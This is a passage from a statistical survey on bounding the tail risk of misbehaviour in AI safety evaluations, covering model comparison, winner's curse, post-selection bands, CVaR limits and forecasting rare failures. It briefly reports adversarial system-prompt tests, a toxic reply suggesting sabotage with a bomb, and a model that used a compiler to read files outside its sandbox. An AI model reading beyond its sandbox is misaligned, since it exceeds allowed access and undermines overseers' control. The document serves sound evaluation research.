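The advice to report intervals over seeds has spread further than the bands themselves. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends bootstrap intervals and cites Agarwal and colleagues, while the misalignment studies above mostly give means, intervals or separate results for each seed. Tuning-curve bands seem to have had little use outside the group that developed them, though *Training neural networks faster with minimal tuning using pre-computed lists of hyperparameters* (2025) used the group's software to draw 70% bands around the results of random search. Both methods were designed to compare algorithms' performance. With the two or three seeds common in misalignment research, a band over runs would cover almost the whole plot.

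## Comparing models and choosing among them

A developer often needs to know whether a new model behaves better than the last one, or which of several checkpoints to release. The simplest comparison is to draw a band around each model's curve and check whether the bands overlap.

For two Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) bands to cover both curves with 95% probability, each band needs 97.5% confidence. With 1,000 transcripts, that gives a margin of 4.7 percentage points. In the running example, 8.0% of model A's transcripts scored 4 or more and none of model B's did. A's true share could be as low as 3.3% and B's as high as 4.7%, so the bands overlap at that threshold.

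But overlap is a poor test, because the true shares could be equal only if both estimates were wrong by almost the full margin, in opposite directions. A band around the difference between the curves is better. *One and two sample Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz-Massart type inequalities for differing underlying distributions* (Underwood and Paillusson, 2024) bounds how far the largest gap between two samples can be from the largest true gap, and its argument also applies to the difference at every score. With 1,000 independent transcripts per model, the margin is 7.2 points, compared with 9.4 from adding two separate margins. A's share at 4 or more is therefore at least 0.8 points higher than B's.

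The two-sample KS test only checks whether the two curves could be identical. If they are, and each sample has n transcripts, then:

P( sup |F̂_A(x) − F̂_B(x)| > d ) ≤ 2 exp(−nd²)

Wei and Dudley (2011), in *Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz Inequalities for the Two-sample Case*, proved that for two samples of equal size n, the constant 2 in the inequality is large enough only when n is at least 458. Smaller samples need a slightly larger constant. With 1,000 transcripts from each model, any gap above 6.1 percentage points between the two empirical distribution functions is significant at the 5% level. The largest gap between A and B is 20 points, so the test decisively rejects the hypothesis that their score distributions are equal. That gap is at a score of 1, where A does better, but the test doesn't establish which model is safer.

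In the tail, exact tests at each threshold work better. Model A has 12 transcripts that score 7 or more, and model B has none. If both models were equally prone to such scores, the chance that all 12 would come from A is about 0.02%. At 8 or more, A has six and B has none, which would happen by chance 1.6% of the time. With Bonferroni's correction for nine thresholds, a test's p-value has to be at most 0.56%, so the tests show that A is worse at the threshold of 7 but don't establish a difference at 8.

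### Both models on the same prompts

If both models answer the same prompts, the samples are no longer independent, which usually makes the comparison more precise. A hard prompt tends to raise both models' scores, and this shared effect cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other.

Suppose a newer checkpoint of model A answers the same 1,000 prompts. The old one scored 5 or more on 40 prompts and the new one on 25, including 22 of the original 40. The 95% interval for the improvement runs from 0.6 to 2.4 percentage points if we account for the pairing, and from just below zero to 3.1 if we ignore it.

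The exact version of this comparison, McNemar's test, uses only the 21 prompts on which the checkpoints disagree. The new checkpoint passes 18 of these and fails 3. If each disagreement were equally likely to favour either checkpoint, the probability of a split at least this favourable to the new one would be 0.07%, which is still significant after correcting for nine thresholds.

To put a band around the whole difference between the two models' distributions, we can resample prompts as in the cluster bootstrap, keeping both models' scores for each prompt together, and record the largest error in the difference at any score. As usual, the bootstrap is weaker in the tail, where exact tests at the nine thresholds are again safer.

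### Stochastic dominance

Sometimes one model is better than another at every point on the curve. Model B would have first-order stochastic dominance over model A if its share of transcripts at or below each score were at least as high as A's. B does not dominate A, because only 50% of its transcripts scored 1, compared with 70% of A's.

Second-order dominance is easier to achieve. It requires B's average score among the worst cases (its CVaR) to be no higher than A's, whatever fraction of cases we include:

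| Worst fraction | Average score, A | Average score, B |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.8 | 3.0 |
| 10% | 4.6 | 3.0 |
| 30% | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| 50% | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 100% (the mean) | 1.6 | 1.6 |

In these samples, B second-order dominates A. If each step up the scale adds at least as much harm as the step below it, B is at least as good as A. A judge's scores are only labels, so they don't guarantee that the steps follow this pattern. If going from 1 to 2 added more harm than any later step, A could be the better model. A comparison based on first-order dominance doesn't need this assumption about the sizes of the steps.

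Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models*, built a ranking method on these ideas. Strict dominance is hard to establish from a sample because it has to hold at every point, so they measure how badly it fails. For first-order dominance, they square the gap between the two models' quantile curves and calculate what share of the total comes from quantiles where the supposed winner does worse. For B over A, this violation ratio is 28%. The second-order version uses running totals of the quantiles and gives a ratio of zero.

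Their method averages each model's violation ratio over all its rivals and tests every pair of models, using the bootstrap to estimate the noise and the Bonferroni correction to account for the number of pairs. It then ranks the models by how many of these tests they win.

They tried it on 12 language models that had answered 5,000 test instructions, combining eight automatic quality metrics into one score per answer. Leaderboards often use the mean win rate, which measures how often a model beats the others but not how badly it loses. Flan-T5 came fifth or sixth by mean win rate, depending on how they combined the metrics, but last by second-order dominance because its worst answers were so poor. StableLM fell from seventh or eighth to tenth or eleventh, while Open Assistant stayed first throughout. When they compared the toxicity of five models separately, first- and second-order dominance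 gave the same ranking on the full set of prompts.

The significance tests suit severity scores less well than the ranking idea does. Their theory assumes continuous scores, and the algorithm resamples each model's scores separately, even though the models answered the same instructions. Nitsure and colleagues do give a corrected variance for paired data. Ranking the models also doesn't bound how often the best one fails.

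*SHARP* (2026) compares models more simply, using the mean, standard deviation and CVaR of their risk scores across prompts. Its main safety measure is the CVaR, which is the average score over the worst 5% of prompts. This emphasis seems right, because a model with second-order dominance over another always has an equal or better CVaR but can have a larger standard deviation, for instance because some of its answers are unusually good.

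Dominance compares whole populations of answers, so the dominant model can still be worse on particular prompts. *Confidence Diagram of Nonparametric Ranking for Uncertainty Assessment in Large Language Models* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024) tests the much stronger claim that one model beats another on every prompt in a domain. It also constructs a set of rankings that contains the true one with a stated probability.

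### Choosing the best checkpoint

When a developer picks the model with the best score, that score probably reflects both ability and luck, and the luck won't carry over to new prompts. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated how much luck inflates the top score on SWE-bench Verified, where 173 models had attempted 500 software tasks. They repeatedly drew a smaller sample of tasks, ranked the models again, and compared the winner's score in the sample with its score on all 500 tasks. After rescaling the difference, they estimated that the 79.2% shared by the two leading models was 0.9 points too high. Seven of the 13 increases in the record during 2025 were smaller than that.

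The winner's curse can distort a bound on rare failures even more. Suppose 20 checkpoints all have a true severe failure rate of 1%, and a developer collects 1,000 independent transcripts from each and picks the checkpoint with the fewest severe failures. That checkpoint will typically have about five, instead of the expected ten. Its unadjusted 95% upper bound will be below the true 1% about 44% of the time.

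Bonferroni's correction works here too. If each of the 20 bounds has an error rate of 0.25%, all of them hold with 95% probability, and so does the bound for the chosen checkpoint. With five severe transcripts, the bound rises from 1.05% to 1.5%. The count must include every checkpoint the developer looked at, and the correction fails if the developer used the results to train later checkpoints.

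Testing the chosen checkpoint again on fresh prompts is usually better. Another 1,000 transcripts would add only 5% to the 20,000 already collected, and the ordinary bound would be valid for them. If fresh prompts are scarce, the developer can split the existing ones, choosing on one half and computing the bound on the other. With no severe transcripts, an even split and Bonferroni's correction for 20 checkpoints both give a bound of 0.60%. Splitting gives a tighter bound than Bonferroni's correction when there are more than 20 checkpoints and a looser one when there are fewer.

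The winner's curse can also make a test stricter. In *When the Winner's Curse Protects*, Chen and Li (2026) consider a developer who picks the best of several models, trains an update to it, and tests the update on the same items. Selection inflates the old model's score, which makes it harder for the update to show an improvement. They prove that a one-sided McNemar test still approves a worthless or harmful update at most 5% of the time, provided the developer fixed the plan for each possible update before seeing the scores. Reusing the old model's answers also allows up to twice as many comparisons for the same amount of evaluation. The guarantee doesn't cover choosing the best of several updates on those items, which would bring back the usual bias.

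### Bands for the models that remain

A developer may want to shortlist candidate models and report a band for each model on the shortlist. Farzaneh and Simeone designed post-selection distributional model evaluation (PS-DME) for this purpose. It controls the false coverage rate, the expected share of reported bands that miss their true curve.

Xu, Wang and Ramdas (2022), in *Post-selection inference for e-value based confidence intervals*, explain why this rate can be high. A scientist might test many vaccines and report an interval only when it lies entirely above zero. If none of the vaccines works, every reported interval is wrong, even though 95% of all the intervals are right.

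PS-DME relies on e-values. An e-value is a non-negative measure of evidence against a hypothesis, with an average of at most 1 when the hypothesis is true. An e-calibrator f converts p-values into e-values. It must never increase as p rises, and the area under it between 0 and 1 must be at most 1. Farzaneh and Simeone use the family

f(p) = (1 − τ) p^(−τ), with τ between 0 and 1.

Suppose there are K candidates, the developer keeps M of them, and the target rate is δ. The method takes three steps:

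1. For a possible true curve, use the DKW inequality to calculate a p-value from its largest gap to the model's ECDF.
2. Convert the p-value into an e-value.
3. Keep the curve inside the band if its e-value is below K/(δM).

The resulting half-width is:

ε = √( ln(2/p*) / (2n) ), where p* = f⁻¹( K/(δM) )

An ordinary DKW band has p* = δ, and Bonferroni's correction has p* = δ/K.

A band misses the true curve only if that curve's e-value reaches K/(δM), so the number of misses is at most δM/K times the sum of the kept models' e-values. Dividing by M shows that the share of misses is at most δ/K times that sum. The sum can't exceed the sum over all K candidates, whose expected value is at most K. The false coverage rate is therefore at most δ, however the developer chose the models and however correlated their scores are.

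#### The two main experiments

Farzaneh and Simeone first tried the method on 2,000 ridge regressions, which are linear models with a penalty on large coefficients. They kept the 1,000 with the smallest average error and set δ to 0.1. With 20 test points, their band's half-width was 0.401. Bonferroni's correction should give 0.515 for 2,000 candidates, but they report 0.498, which is the value for 1,000. Their formulas give 0.387 for an even split, slightly narrower than their band, although they describe their band as much narrower.

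In the other experiment, a small Qwen model translated questions into SQL, a database language, under 43 decoding settings, including different temperatures, choosing the best of several attempts, and repeated revision. The experiment used 50 test questions and kept the 30 settings with the lowest average loss. PS-DME guaranteed a lower loss than sample splitting did, but the splits used 60% to 80% of the questions for selection and left only 10 to 20 for the bands. An even split would have given almost the same half-width as PS-DME.

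The experiments also give little evidence that ignoring selection does harm when a developer keeps so many candidates. With the ridge models, where the true curves were known, uncorrected bands missed 8% to 11% of the time, close to the 10% target. On a second SQL benchmark, where the true curves were unknown, they missed 37% of the time. But if the check compared 100 questions with 100 others, as in the main SQL test, sampling noise alone would produce a miss rate of about 37% for continuous scores.

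#### PS-DME and Bonferroni's correction

The next table gives half-widths for n = 50 and δ = 0.1, for the SQL experiment and for a developer who keeps one of 20 checkpoints. The harmonic method comes from Benjamini and Yekutieli. Xu, Wang and Ramdas show that it amounts to using a different e-calibrator.

| Method | p*, 30 of 43 kept | Half-width | p*, 1 of 20 kept | Half-width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
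| No correction (not valid) | 10% | 0.173 | 10% | 0.173 |
| Harmonic method | 1.6% | 0.220 | 0.14% | 0.270 |
| PS-DME, best τ | 0.48% | 0.246 | 0.02% | 0.302 |
| Bonferroni | 0.23% | 0.260 | 0.50% | 0.245 |
| Even split, 25 for the band | 10% | 0.245 | 10% | 0.245 |

PS-DME is only slightly narrower than Bonferroni's correction in the SQL case and much wider when one checkpoint remains. To see why, start with an error rate of δM/K per band, which is 7.0% for the SQL settings and 0.5% for the checkpoints. Each method divides this by a different penalty:

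- Bonferroni's penalty is M, so it is 30 for the SQL settings but 1 for a single checkpoint.
- PS-DME's is e × ln(1/p*), where e is about 2.718. This is the cost of converting p-values into e-values, and it comes to 14.5 for the SQL settings and 22.9 for the checkpoint.
- The harmonic method's is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K, which is 4.35 for 43 candidates and 3.6 for 20.

PS-DME gives narrower bands than Bonferroni's correction once M exceeds e × ln(K/δ), the point at which their penalties are equal. Whatever the sample size, M must be at least 17 of the 43 settings, or 15 of the 20 checkpoints. With the harmonic method, 5 settings or 4 checkpoints are enough. The harmonic method beats PS-DME in both columns, and unlike finding the best τ, it doesn't require the developer to know M in advance. PS-DME's guarantee holds for any e-calibrator, so its users could switch to the harmonic one.

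Bonferroni's correction also gives a stronger guarantee, because it limits the chance that at least one band is wrong to 10%, whereas a false coverage rate of 10% allows an average of three wrong bands out of 30. If the developer then releases the model whose band looks best, that band may well be wrong, and the false coverage rate doesn't limit the chance of this. For a single released model, Bonferroni's correction or a fresh test seems better. The false coverage rate suits a shortlist if no one will draw a conclusion about a single model from it.

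### Audits with dozens of dimensions

An audit that scores many kinds of misbehaviour creates the same problem within one model. Anthropic's behavioural audit gives a separate 95% interval for each of several dozen dimensions. With 40 dimensions, about two intervals would miss the true value on average, and if the errors were independent, at least one would miss it 87% of the time. Bonferroni's correction would widen each interval for a mean by about 65%.

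For rare failures, the correction costs less than one might expect. With no severe transcripts among n independent scenarios, the upper bound is roughly ln(B/0.05)/n, where B is the number of bounds that must hold together. B is inside the logarithm, so even a large increase has a modest effect. For 2,100 scenarios:

| Bounds that hold together | B | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| One dimension, one threshold | 1 | 0.14% |
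| 40 dimensions, one threshold | 40 | 0.32% |
| 40 dimensions, nine thresholds | 360 | 0.42% |
| The same for five models | 1,800 | 0.50% |

A developer could therefore cover every dimension and threshold with a bound about three times as large as the single one. This seems worth doing, because readers will look for the worst dimension and developers will tend to discuss the dimensions that changed most.

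If a system card discussed only five of the 40 dimensions, the developer could control the false coverage rate instead. But with the harmonic method, the error rate allowed per bound would be 0.146%, only slightly above Bonferroni's 0.125%, and the developer would lose the guarantee that all the bounds hold.

Scores on different dimensions are also correlated, since a transcript that shows fraud will often show deception too. A bootstrap that resamples scenarios, keeping each scenario's scores together, can use this correlation to narrow the intervals for the means. As before, the bootstrap does not help with a dimension that has no severe transcripts.

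## Which tail-risk claims need a band

A claim about severe behaviour needs a band if the scores influenced its wording, or if it covers many points on the curve. If the developer fixed one threshold beforehand, a band only loosens the limit. The table sorts the common claims and gives model A's 95% limits. The band is the nine-threshold band (exact binomial bounds with Bonferroni's correction).

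| Claim | What it needs | Limit for model A |
|---|---|---|
| Share scoring 8 or more, threshold fixed in advance | One exact binomial bound | 1.2% |
| The same share, threshold chosen after seeing the scores | A band | 1.5% |
| Shares at every threshold | A band | From 33.8% at 2 down to 0.5% at 10 |
| 95th percentile, fixed in advance | One of the sorted scores | 5 |
| Every percentile | A band | 5 at the 95th, 8 at the 99th, and so on |
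| Average score of the worst 5% | A band over the whole tail, or a direct bound on the average | 6.8 or 6.1 |
| A share far below 1 in n | More transcripts, or an assumption about the tail (next section) | – |

### One threshold or one percentile

A band must hold at other thresholds as well as at a score of 8, and this extra requirement can only raise its limit at 8. The exact binomial bound is therefore the better choice when the threshold is fixed.

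That bound also applies to higher thresholds with the same confidence. If at most 1.9% of conversations score 7 or more, then at most 1.9% score 8 or more, and the same limit holds for 9 and 10. The nine-threshold band is tighter at 9 (0.9%) and 10 (0.5%), and it also covers the thresholds below 7, which the single bound does not.

#### Certified shares of risky prompts

In *BEAVER*, Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) made a claim of this kind about prompts. Their program bounds the probability that a model's response to one prompt breaks a fixed rule, such as a ban on leaking email addresses. It repeatedly takes the most probable unfinished response, reads off the probability of every possible next token, and checks each finished response against the rule. The gap between its lower and upper bounds is the total probability of the responses it has not resolved.

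They called a prompt risky if the model's response would break the rule more than 10% of the time. For each of three tasks, they drew 300 prompts that combined an ordinary request with an adversarial system prompt, and computed an exact binomial interval for the share of risky prompts. On the insecure-code task, 155 of the 300 prompts were risky for Llama 3.3 70B, so with 95% confidence at least 46% of such prompts are risky. They did not need a band because they fixed the 10% cutoff in advance.

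These certificates show that a model is dangerous, but not that it is safe. The same data would support an upper limit on the share of risky prompts, because the program also certifies some prompts as safe. In the toxicity test, Qwen3-4B was risky on 54 prompts, safe on 142 and unresolved on 104. The published lower limit on that share is 14%. Counting every unresolved prompt as risky gives an upper limit of about 58%.

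A reader might prefer a 1% cutoff to a 10% one. A two-sided KS band over the 300 prompts would cover every cutoff, and it would lower Llama's 46% only to 44%, because the KS band works best for shares near one half. The program also bounds each prompt's true failure rate directly, so it doesn't have to estimate that rate from a handful of answers. But it requires the model's token probabilities, and the responses in these tests were at most 32 tokens long.

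#### Percentiles

A percentile fixed in advance does not need a band either. The 962nd lowest of model A's 1,000 scores is 5. If the population's 95th percentile were above 5, at least 5% of the population would score above 5, but at most 38 transcripts in the sample do. Fewer than 5% of samples would have so few, so we can say with 95% confidence that the 95th percentile is at most 5. The KS band gives a looser upper bound of 7, the 989th lowest score.

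In *Prompt Risk Control*, Zollo, Morrill and colleagues (2024) used a percentile to choose a chatbot's system prompt. They wanted the most helpful of 20 candidates, provided that at least 92.5% of its replies scored 0.05 or lower for toxicity. They generated replies to 3,500 user queries with Flan-T5-XXL, an open model, and drew a Berk-Jones band for each candidate. The candidate with the best average helpfulness failed the condition. Its reply at the 92.5th percentile of toxicity suggested using a bomb to sabotage a roller coaster. The most helpful candidate that passed also stayed within the limit on new queries.

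The company did not need a band to make this choice. With one exact test per candidate, corrected for 20 candidates, a prompt would pass if no more than about 6.3% of its replies exceeded the toxicity limit. Using a KS band with the same correction would lower that threshold to 4.6%. The band becomes useful if the company later wants a different percentile or an average over the worst replies, because the company can read either one off the same band without further correction.

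Zollo and colleagues also adapted the band to a population that differs from the sample. They had toxicity scores for 40,000 ordinary examples, and about 39,000 unscored prompts from people deliberately trying to provoke harmful replies. The method takes four steps:

1. Train a classifier to tell the two sets apart, and use it to estimate how much more common each kind of prompt is in the hostile set.
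2. Keep each scored example with a probability proportional to that estimate, so that the remaining examples resemble the hostile set.
3. Draw a band for the remaining examples.
4. Widen it to allow for errors in the estimates from step 1.

The median toxicity on held-out hostile prompts was 0.00083. The upper limit from the ordinary examples alone was too low, at 0.00078. The adjusted limit was high enough, but at 0.0154 it was about 19 times the actual median. The adjustment also assumes that the ordinary and hostile sets differ only in how common each kind of prompt is. A limit on the tail would probably be even looser, because fewer of the remaining examples would fall in the tail.

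### The average of the worst cases

CVaR depends on the curve's whole upper end, so a bound at one threshold gives only a rough limit. On a scale from 1 to 10, let S(x) be the tail share at x and β the fraction of worst cases to average over. Then:

CVaR = 1 + the sum, for x from 2 to 10, of min(1, S(x)/β)

The average score of the worst cases equals 1, the lowest score, plus the shares of those cases that reach each higher threshold. For the worst 5% of model A's sample, thresholds 2 to 4 each add 1, because more than 5% of all transcripts reach them. Thresholds 5 to 9 add 0.80, 0.44, 0.24, 0.12 and 0.04, which brings the average to 5.6.

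To get an upper limit, we replace each sample share with the band's upper limit for that share. With the one-sided KS band, the thresholds from 2 to 7 each add a full point, and the last three add 0.89, 0.81 and 0.77. The total is 9.5, the limit given in the section on the KS band.

With the nine-threshold band, only the thresholds from 2 to 5 add a full point each. The rest add 0.73, 0.48, 0.31, 0.18 and 0.10, which brings the total to 6.8 when added to the minimum score of 1. Even the single exact bound at 7 does better than the KS band. The highest average it allows is about 7.5, which would occur if 1.9% of conversations scored 10 and the rest of the worst 5% scored 6.

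| Worst fraction | Sample average | Direct bound | Nine-threshold band | KS band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.8 | 8.4 | 9.4 | 10 |
| 5% | 5.6 | 6.1 | 6.8 | 9.5 |
| 10% | 4.6 | 5.0 | 5.5 | 7.1 |
| 100% (the mean) | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.0 |

The direct bound adds 1.645 standard errors to the sample average. It relies on the normal approximation, and the top row is the least trustworthy because it depends on ten transcripts. The direct bound's confidence level applies to each row separately, while a band's applies to all the limits in its column at once.

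#### Quantile Risk Control

The substitution works for many other summaries. Snell, Zollo and colleagues (2022), in *Quantile Risk Control*, consider any weighted average of the quantiles:

R = ∫ ψ(p) F⁻¹(p) dp

Here F⁻¹(p) is the p-quantile, and the weights ψ(p) are non-negative and integrate to 1. Equal weights give the mean, and equal weights on only the top 5% of quantiles give the CVaR of the worst 5%. The lower edge of a band for F describes the worst population that the band allows. If the band contains F, each quantile of this worst population is at least as high as the corresponding true quantile, so the same holds for any weighted average of the quantiles. One band therefore gives upper bounds on all these summaries at once, including ones chosen after seeing the data.

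Snell and colleagues tested the approach on a model that lists the objects in a photo. Each photo gets a loss between 0 and 1, depending on which objects the model misses or wrongly includes. They used 500 photos to choose among 500 settings and corrected for the number of settings.

| Summary | Loss on new photos | Method aimed at this summary | Berk-Jones band | KS band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.05 | 0.055 | 0.088 | 0.142 |
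| 90th percentile | 0.13–0.15 | 0.166 | 0.179 | 0.287 |
| Average of the worst 10% | 0.21–0.23 | 0.419 | 0.453 | 0.971 |

The KS limit on the worst 10% is almost the maximum possible loss. The best limit in that row comes from a truncated Berk-Jones band, which leaves out the curve below the 90th percentile and so can use more of its permitted error in the tail. Exact bounds at 50 percentiles with Bonferroni's correction gave a limit of 0.454, almost the same as the full Berk-Jones band's. Even the best limit is about twice the observed loss, partly because of the correction for 500 settings.

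A band is also more conservative than any single summary requires. In two further experiments with a single fixed setting and 95% bands, the true curve fell partly outside the Berk-Jones band in about 2% of 1,000 trials, but the limit computed from the band was never wrong. An error at one point on the curve rarely matters for an average over many points.

A valid limit on the tail may still be poor if the developer chose the model by a different measure. In a test on labelling emotions in text, choosing the setting with the best limit on the mean gave a CVaR limit of 0.70, compared with 0.57 when the setting was chosen for CVaR.

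#### The end of the scale

The upper bound on CVaR is finite only because the scale stops at 10. A KS band always allows for some of the population to score above the highest observed score, and if scores had no maximum, those cases could raise CVaR without limit.

*Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* shows that a confidence band can bound any percentile it reaches, but can bound a tail average only if the outcomes have a known limit in that tail. The paper simulates randomised software and defines CVaR as the average of the lowest 30% of outcomes. For one program, whose outcomes cannot fall below zero, the CVaR estimate was 8.90 from 100 runs, with an interval from 4.56 to 10.14, and 8.71 from 1,000 runs, with an interval from 7.28 to 9.21. The same bands gave no upper limit on the ordinary mean, because the outcomes had no known maximum. For another program, the tool could not establish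 a minimum either, so it gave an interval for the 30th percentile but none for CVaR.

#### Direct bounds

A bound computed for CVaR alone can be tighter than one derived from a band. Chen and colleagues, whose filter for toxic answers appeared in the section on judges, treat the sample CVaR as an L-statistic, a weighted average of the sorted scores. Its error is approximately normal in large samples, so they add a margin based on its standard error, as in the "direct bound" column for model A.

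Shi, Xi and colleagues (2026) report in *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control* that the L-statistic method fails in small samples. They used it with 200 cases to choose a setting that should keep the average loss of the worst 20% below 0.4 with 90% confidence. On three tasks, that loss stayed below 0.4 only about 84% of the time.

Most of that shortfall probably comes from how they measured success. A trial succeeded if the worst 20% of 500 new cases had an average loss below 0.4, and that average has its own sampling error. A bound with exactly 90% coverage of the population's CVaR would pass this test only about 86% of the time. The normal approximation therefore seems to have lowered the success rate by about two percentage points, at least when the tail contained 40 of the 200 cases, and it could do much worse with ten cases in the tail.

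Shi and colleagues propose an alternative designed for finite samples:

1. Sort the n calibration losses. They divide the range of possible losses into n + 1 bins.
2. Consider m new cases from the same population. Before anyone sees the data, every way of distributing m cases among the bins is equally likely.
3. Simulate many such distributions, and give each new case the highest loss in its bin.
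4. Compute the CVaR each time. The 90th percentile of the results is the upper limit.

For the photo-labelling task, the average loss of the worst 20% was typically 0.08 away from the target of 0.4 with the new method. With a truncated Berk-Jones band it was 0.33 away, and this excess caution made the model list 6.8 objects per photo instead of 3.3. The new method's coverage was above 90% in all six main tests, which used CVaR and a related average of percentiles.

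The argument behind step 2 calls for some caution because the distributions are equally likely only over repeated calibration samples, while the simulation keeps one sample fixed. In any particular sample, some bins are more likely than others to receive new cases. It would be sensible to check the method's coverage on simulated severity scores before using it for a safety claim. The guarantee also covers only a finite set of new cases. For a claim about the whole population, we can let m go to infinity, which would put model A's limit for the worst 5% at about 6.3, between the direct bound and the nine-threshold band.

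#### CVaR as a headline number

*SHARP* reports CVaR scores for 11 models over the worst 5% of prompts, ranging from 1.69 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 8.40 for Llama 3.1 405B. Each score rests on only about 45 of the 901 prompts, but the main table gives no intervals. *SHARP* reports bootstrap intervals separately, and they distinguish 80% of the 55 pairs of models. In its main text, *SHARP* describes Gemini 1.5 Pro (3.50) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (3.78) as meaningfully different, but the gap between them is one of the smallest between neighbours in the ranking, and *SHARP* warns that some neighbours are indistinguishable.

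A KS band would be useless for *SHARP*. Its risk scores are logarithmic, and a single dimension of harm can contribute up to 13.8. With 901 prompts, the band would allow about 4% of them to score that high, so the upper limit on every model's CVaR would be above 11. The bootstrap is much more informative, but it can't account for prompts worse than any in the sample.

The paper proposes excluding every model whose CVaR exceeds some tolerance. If a developer applied this rule to the sample figure, a model slightly above the tolerance would pass about half the time. Comparing the upper limit with the tolerance would prevent this, but it would also reject some acceptable models.

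### Whether developers should have to publish bands

The main argument for requiring bands is that a band's limit holds whichever threshold a developer picks, so searching for a favorable one is pointless. A severe score has no standard definition. Bloom's threshold is 7, Anthropic reported evaluation awareness at 6 or higher, and OpenAI's simulated deployment used level 3 on a different scale. Without a band, a developer could pick the most flattering threshold, perhaps without intending to mislead anyone.

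Snell and colleagues add that the requirements may change after the test. An auditor might ask for the worst 1% instead of the worst 5%, or a regulator might set a threshold the developer had not considered, and the existing band already contains the answer in either case.

Critics can object that the band requires too many transcripts. At a threshold of 8, the nine-threshold band raises model A's limit from 1.2% to 1.5%. To bring the limit back down to 1.2% at the same failure rate, the developer would need about 2,000 transcripts instead of 1,000. Snell and colleagues concede that a method aimed at one summary can be tighter when the summary is known beforehand. Medical researchers solve the same problem by registering a trial's main outcome before the trial starts. A developer could likewise register a threshold, along with the judge, the scenarios and the sample size, and then use the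 exact bound.

Registration works only if outsiders can verify that it preceded the results, which they can't do if the threshold first appears in a system card beside the results. Registration also helps only readers who care about the registered threshold. If the threshold were 7, a reader worried about scores of 9 or 10 would have to rely on the limit of 1.9%. A change of judge can also change what a 7 means, so the developer may have good reason to revise the threshold after seeing some transcripts, which brings back the original problem.

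Readers need a band only when they choose a threshold after looking at the counts, or when they rely on one that someone else chose that way. A reader who decided on 9 before opening the system card can take the count at 9 and compute an exact bound with 95% coverage. The number of transcripts at each score is more useful to that reader than a band. Letting readers apply their own threshold is therefore a weaker reason to publish a band than it seems.

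Bands also do not correct for other kinds of selection. A developer can still try several judges or scenario sets and publish the best result, or keep adding transcripts until the curve looks good. *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* addresses the second problem by allowing repeated looks at the data if the developer halves the permitted error each time and plans the sample sizes beforehand. With a total error of 5%, the first look could come at 1,000 transcripts with an error rate of 2.5%, the second at 4,000 with 1.25%, and the third at 9,000 with 0.625%. The one-sided KS margin at the first look would rise from 3.9 to 4.3 points.

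The two sides can have most of what they want, because Bonferroni's correction doesn't require the error rate to be split equally among the thresholds. If the developer registers 8 as its main threshold, gives that bound an error rate of 4%, and divides the remaining 1% among the other eight thresholds, all nine bounds still hold simultaneously with 95% confidence.

| Threshold | One threshold only | Equal split | 4% for the main threshold |
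|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 5.2% | 5.8% | 6.2% |
| 7 or more | 1.9% | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| 8 or more (main) | 1.2% | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| 9 or more | 0.6% | 0.9% | 1.1% |
| 10 | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.7% |

At the main threshold, the limit rises only from 1.18% to 1.22%, and readers also get a valid limit at every other threshold. It seems reasonable to require this band, along with the count at each score, for whole-number severity scores. Requiring a KS band would be much harder to defend, because it is so loose in the tail.

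## Risks rarer than the sample can show

To claim with 95% confidence that a model misbehaves in fewer than 1 in 10,000 conversations, a developer needs about 30,000 independent trials without a failure. That is seven times the number of investigations in Anthropic's behavioural audit. A limit of 1 in a million takes about 3 million trials. Language models answer billions of queries a day, so even these limits allow many failures. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a billion queries would produce 100,000 failures. Showing that a billion queries will cause fewer than one failure on average would take 3 billion trials.

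A model also has to be much safer than the claimed limit to pass such a test reliably. If its true failure rate were 1 in 20,000, half the limit, it would get through 30,000 conversations without a failure only 22% of the time. To pass 95% of the time, it would have to fail less than once in about 580,000 conversations.

Anthropic accepts that its audit can't measure such low rates. It says of some behaviours that "no feasible number of investigations could characterize them well", and considers this an inherent limit of behavioural testing. Rare behaviour can also go unnoticed when it occurs. In one of thousands of trials run by an outside partner, Claude Fable 5.1 used a compiler to read files outside its sandbox. The partner then searched its older results and found that Fable 5 had done the same.

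No valid method can routinely give a limit much below 3/n unless it assumes something about the failures that the sample missed (see the section on narrower bands). The methods below all make such an assumption.

### Extrapolating from near misses

A harmless answer doesn't show how close the model came to a harmful one. Two prompts may both get refusals, although the model would comply with one of them once in 1,000 tries and with the other once in a billion. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this probability the prompt's elicitation probability. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, they use the riskiest prompts in a small evaluation to forecast the riskiest prompts in a large deployment:

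1. Find the elicitation probability p of each prompt. If the harmful output is one fixed sentence, the model's token probabilities give p in a single pass, however small it is.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, estimate S(ψ), the share of prompts that score higher, and fit the straight line ln S(ψ) = aψ + b.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1 in n, which gives ψ = −(ln n + b)/a, and convert this score back to a probability.

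If the line is straight, every tenfold increase in n multiplies −ln p by the same factor. Suppose the riskiest 1 in 100 prompts have an elicitation probability of at least 0.01%, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 have at least 0.1%. Then −ln p has fallen from 9.2 to 6.9, a factor of 0.75, and the forecast continues at that rate:

| Riskiest prompt in | −ln p | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.2 | 0.01% (measured) |
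| 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.1% (measured) |
| 10,000 | 5.2 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 | 3.9 | 2.1% |
| 1 million | 2.9 | 5.4% |
| 1 billion | 1.2 | 29% |

The same curve gives the chance that the model fails at least once when it answers n prompts once each, which is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). This chance can be high even if no single prompt is very risky.

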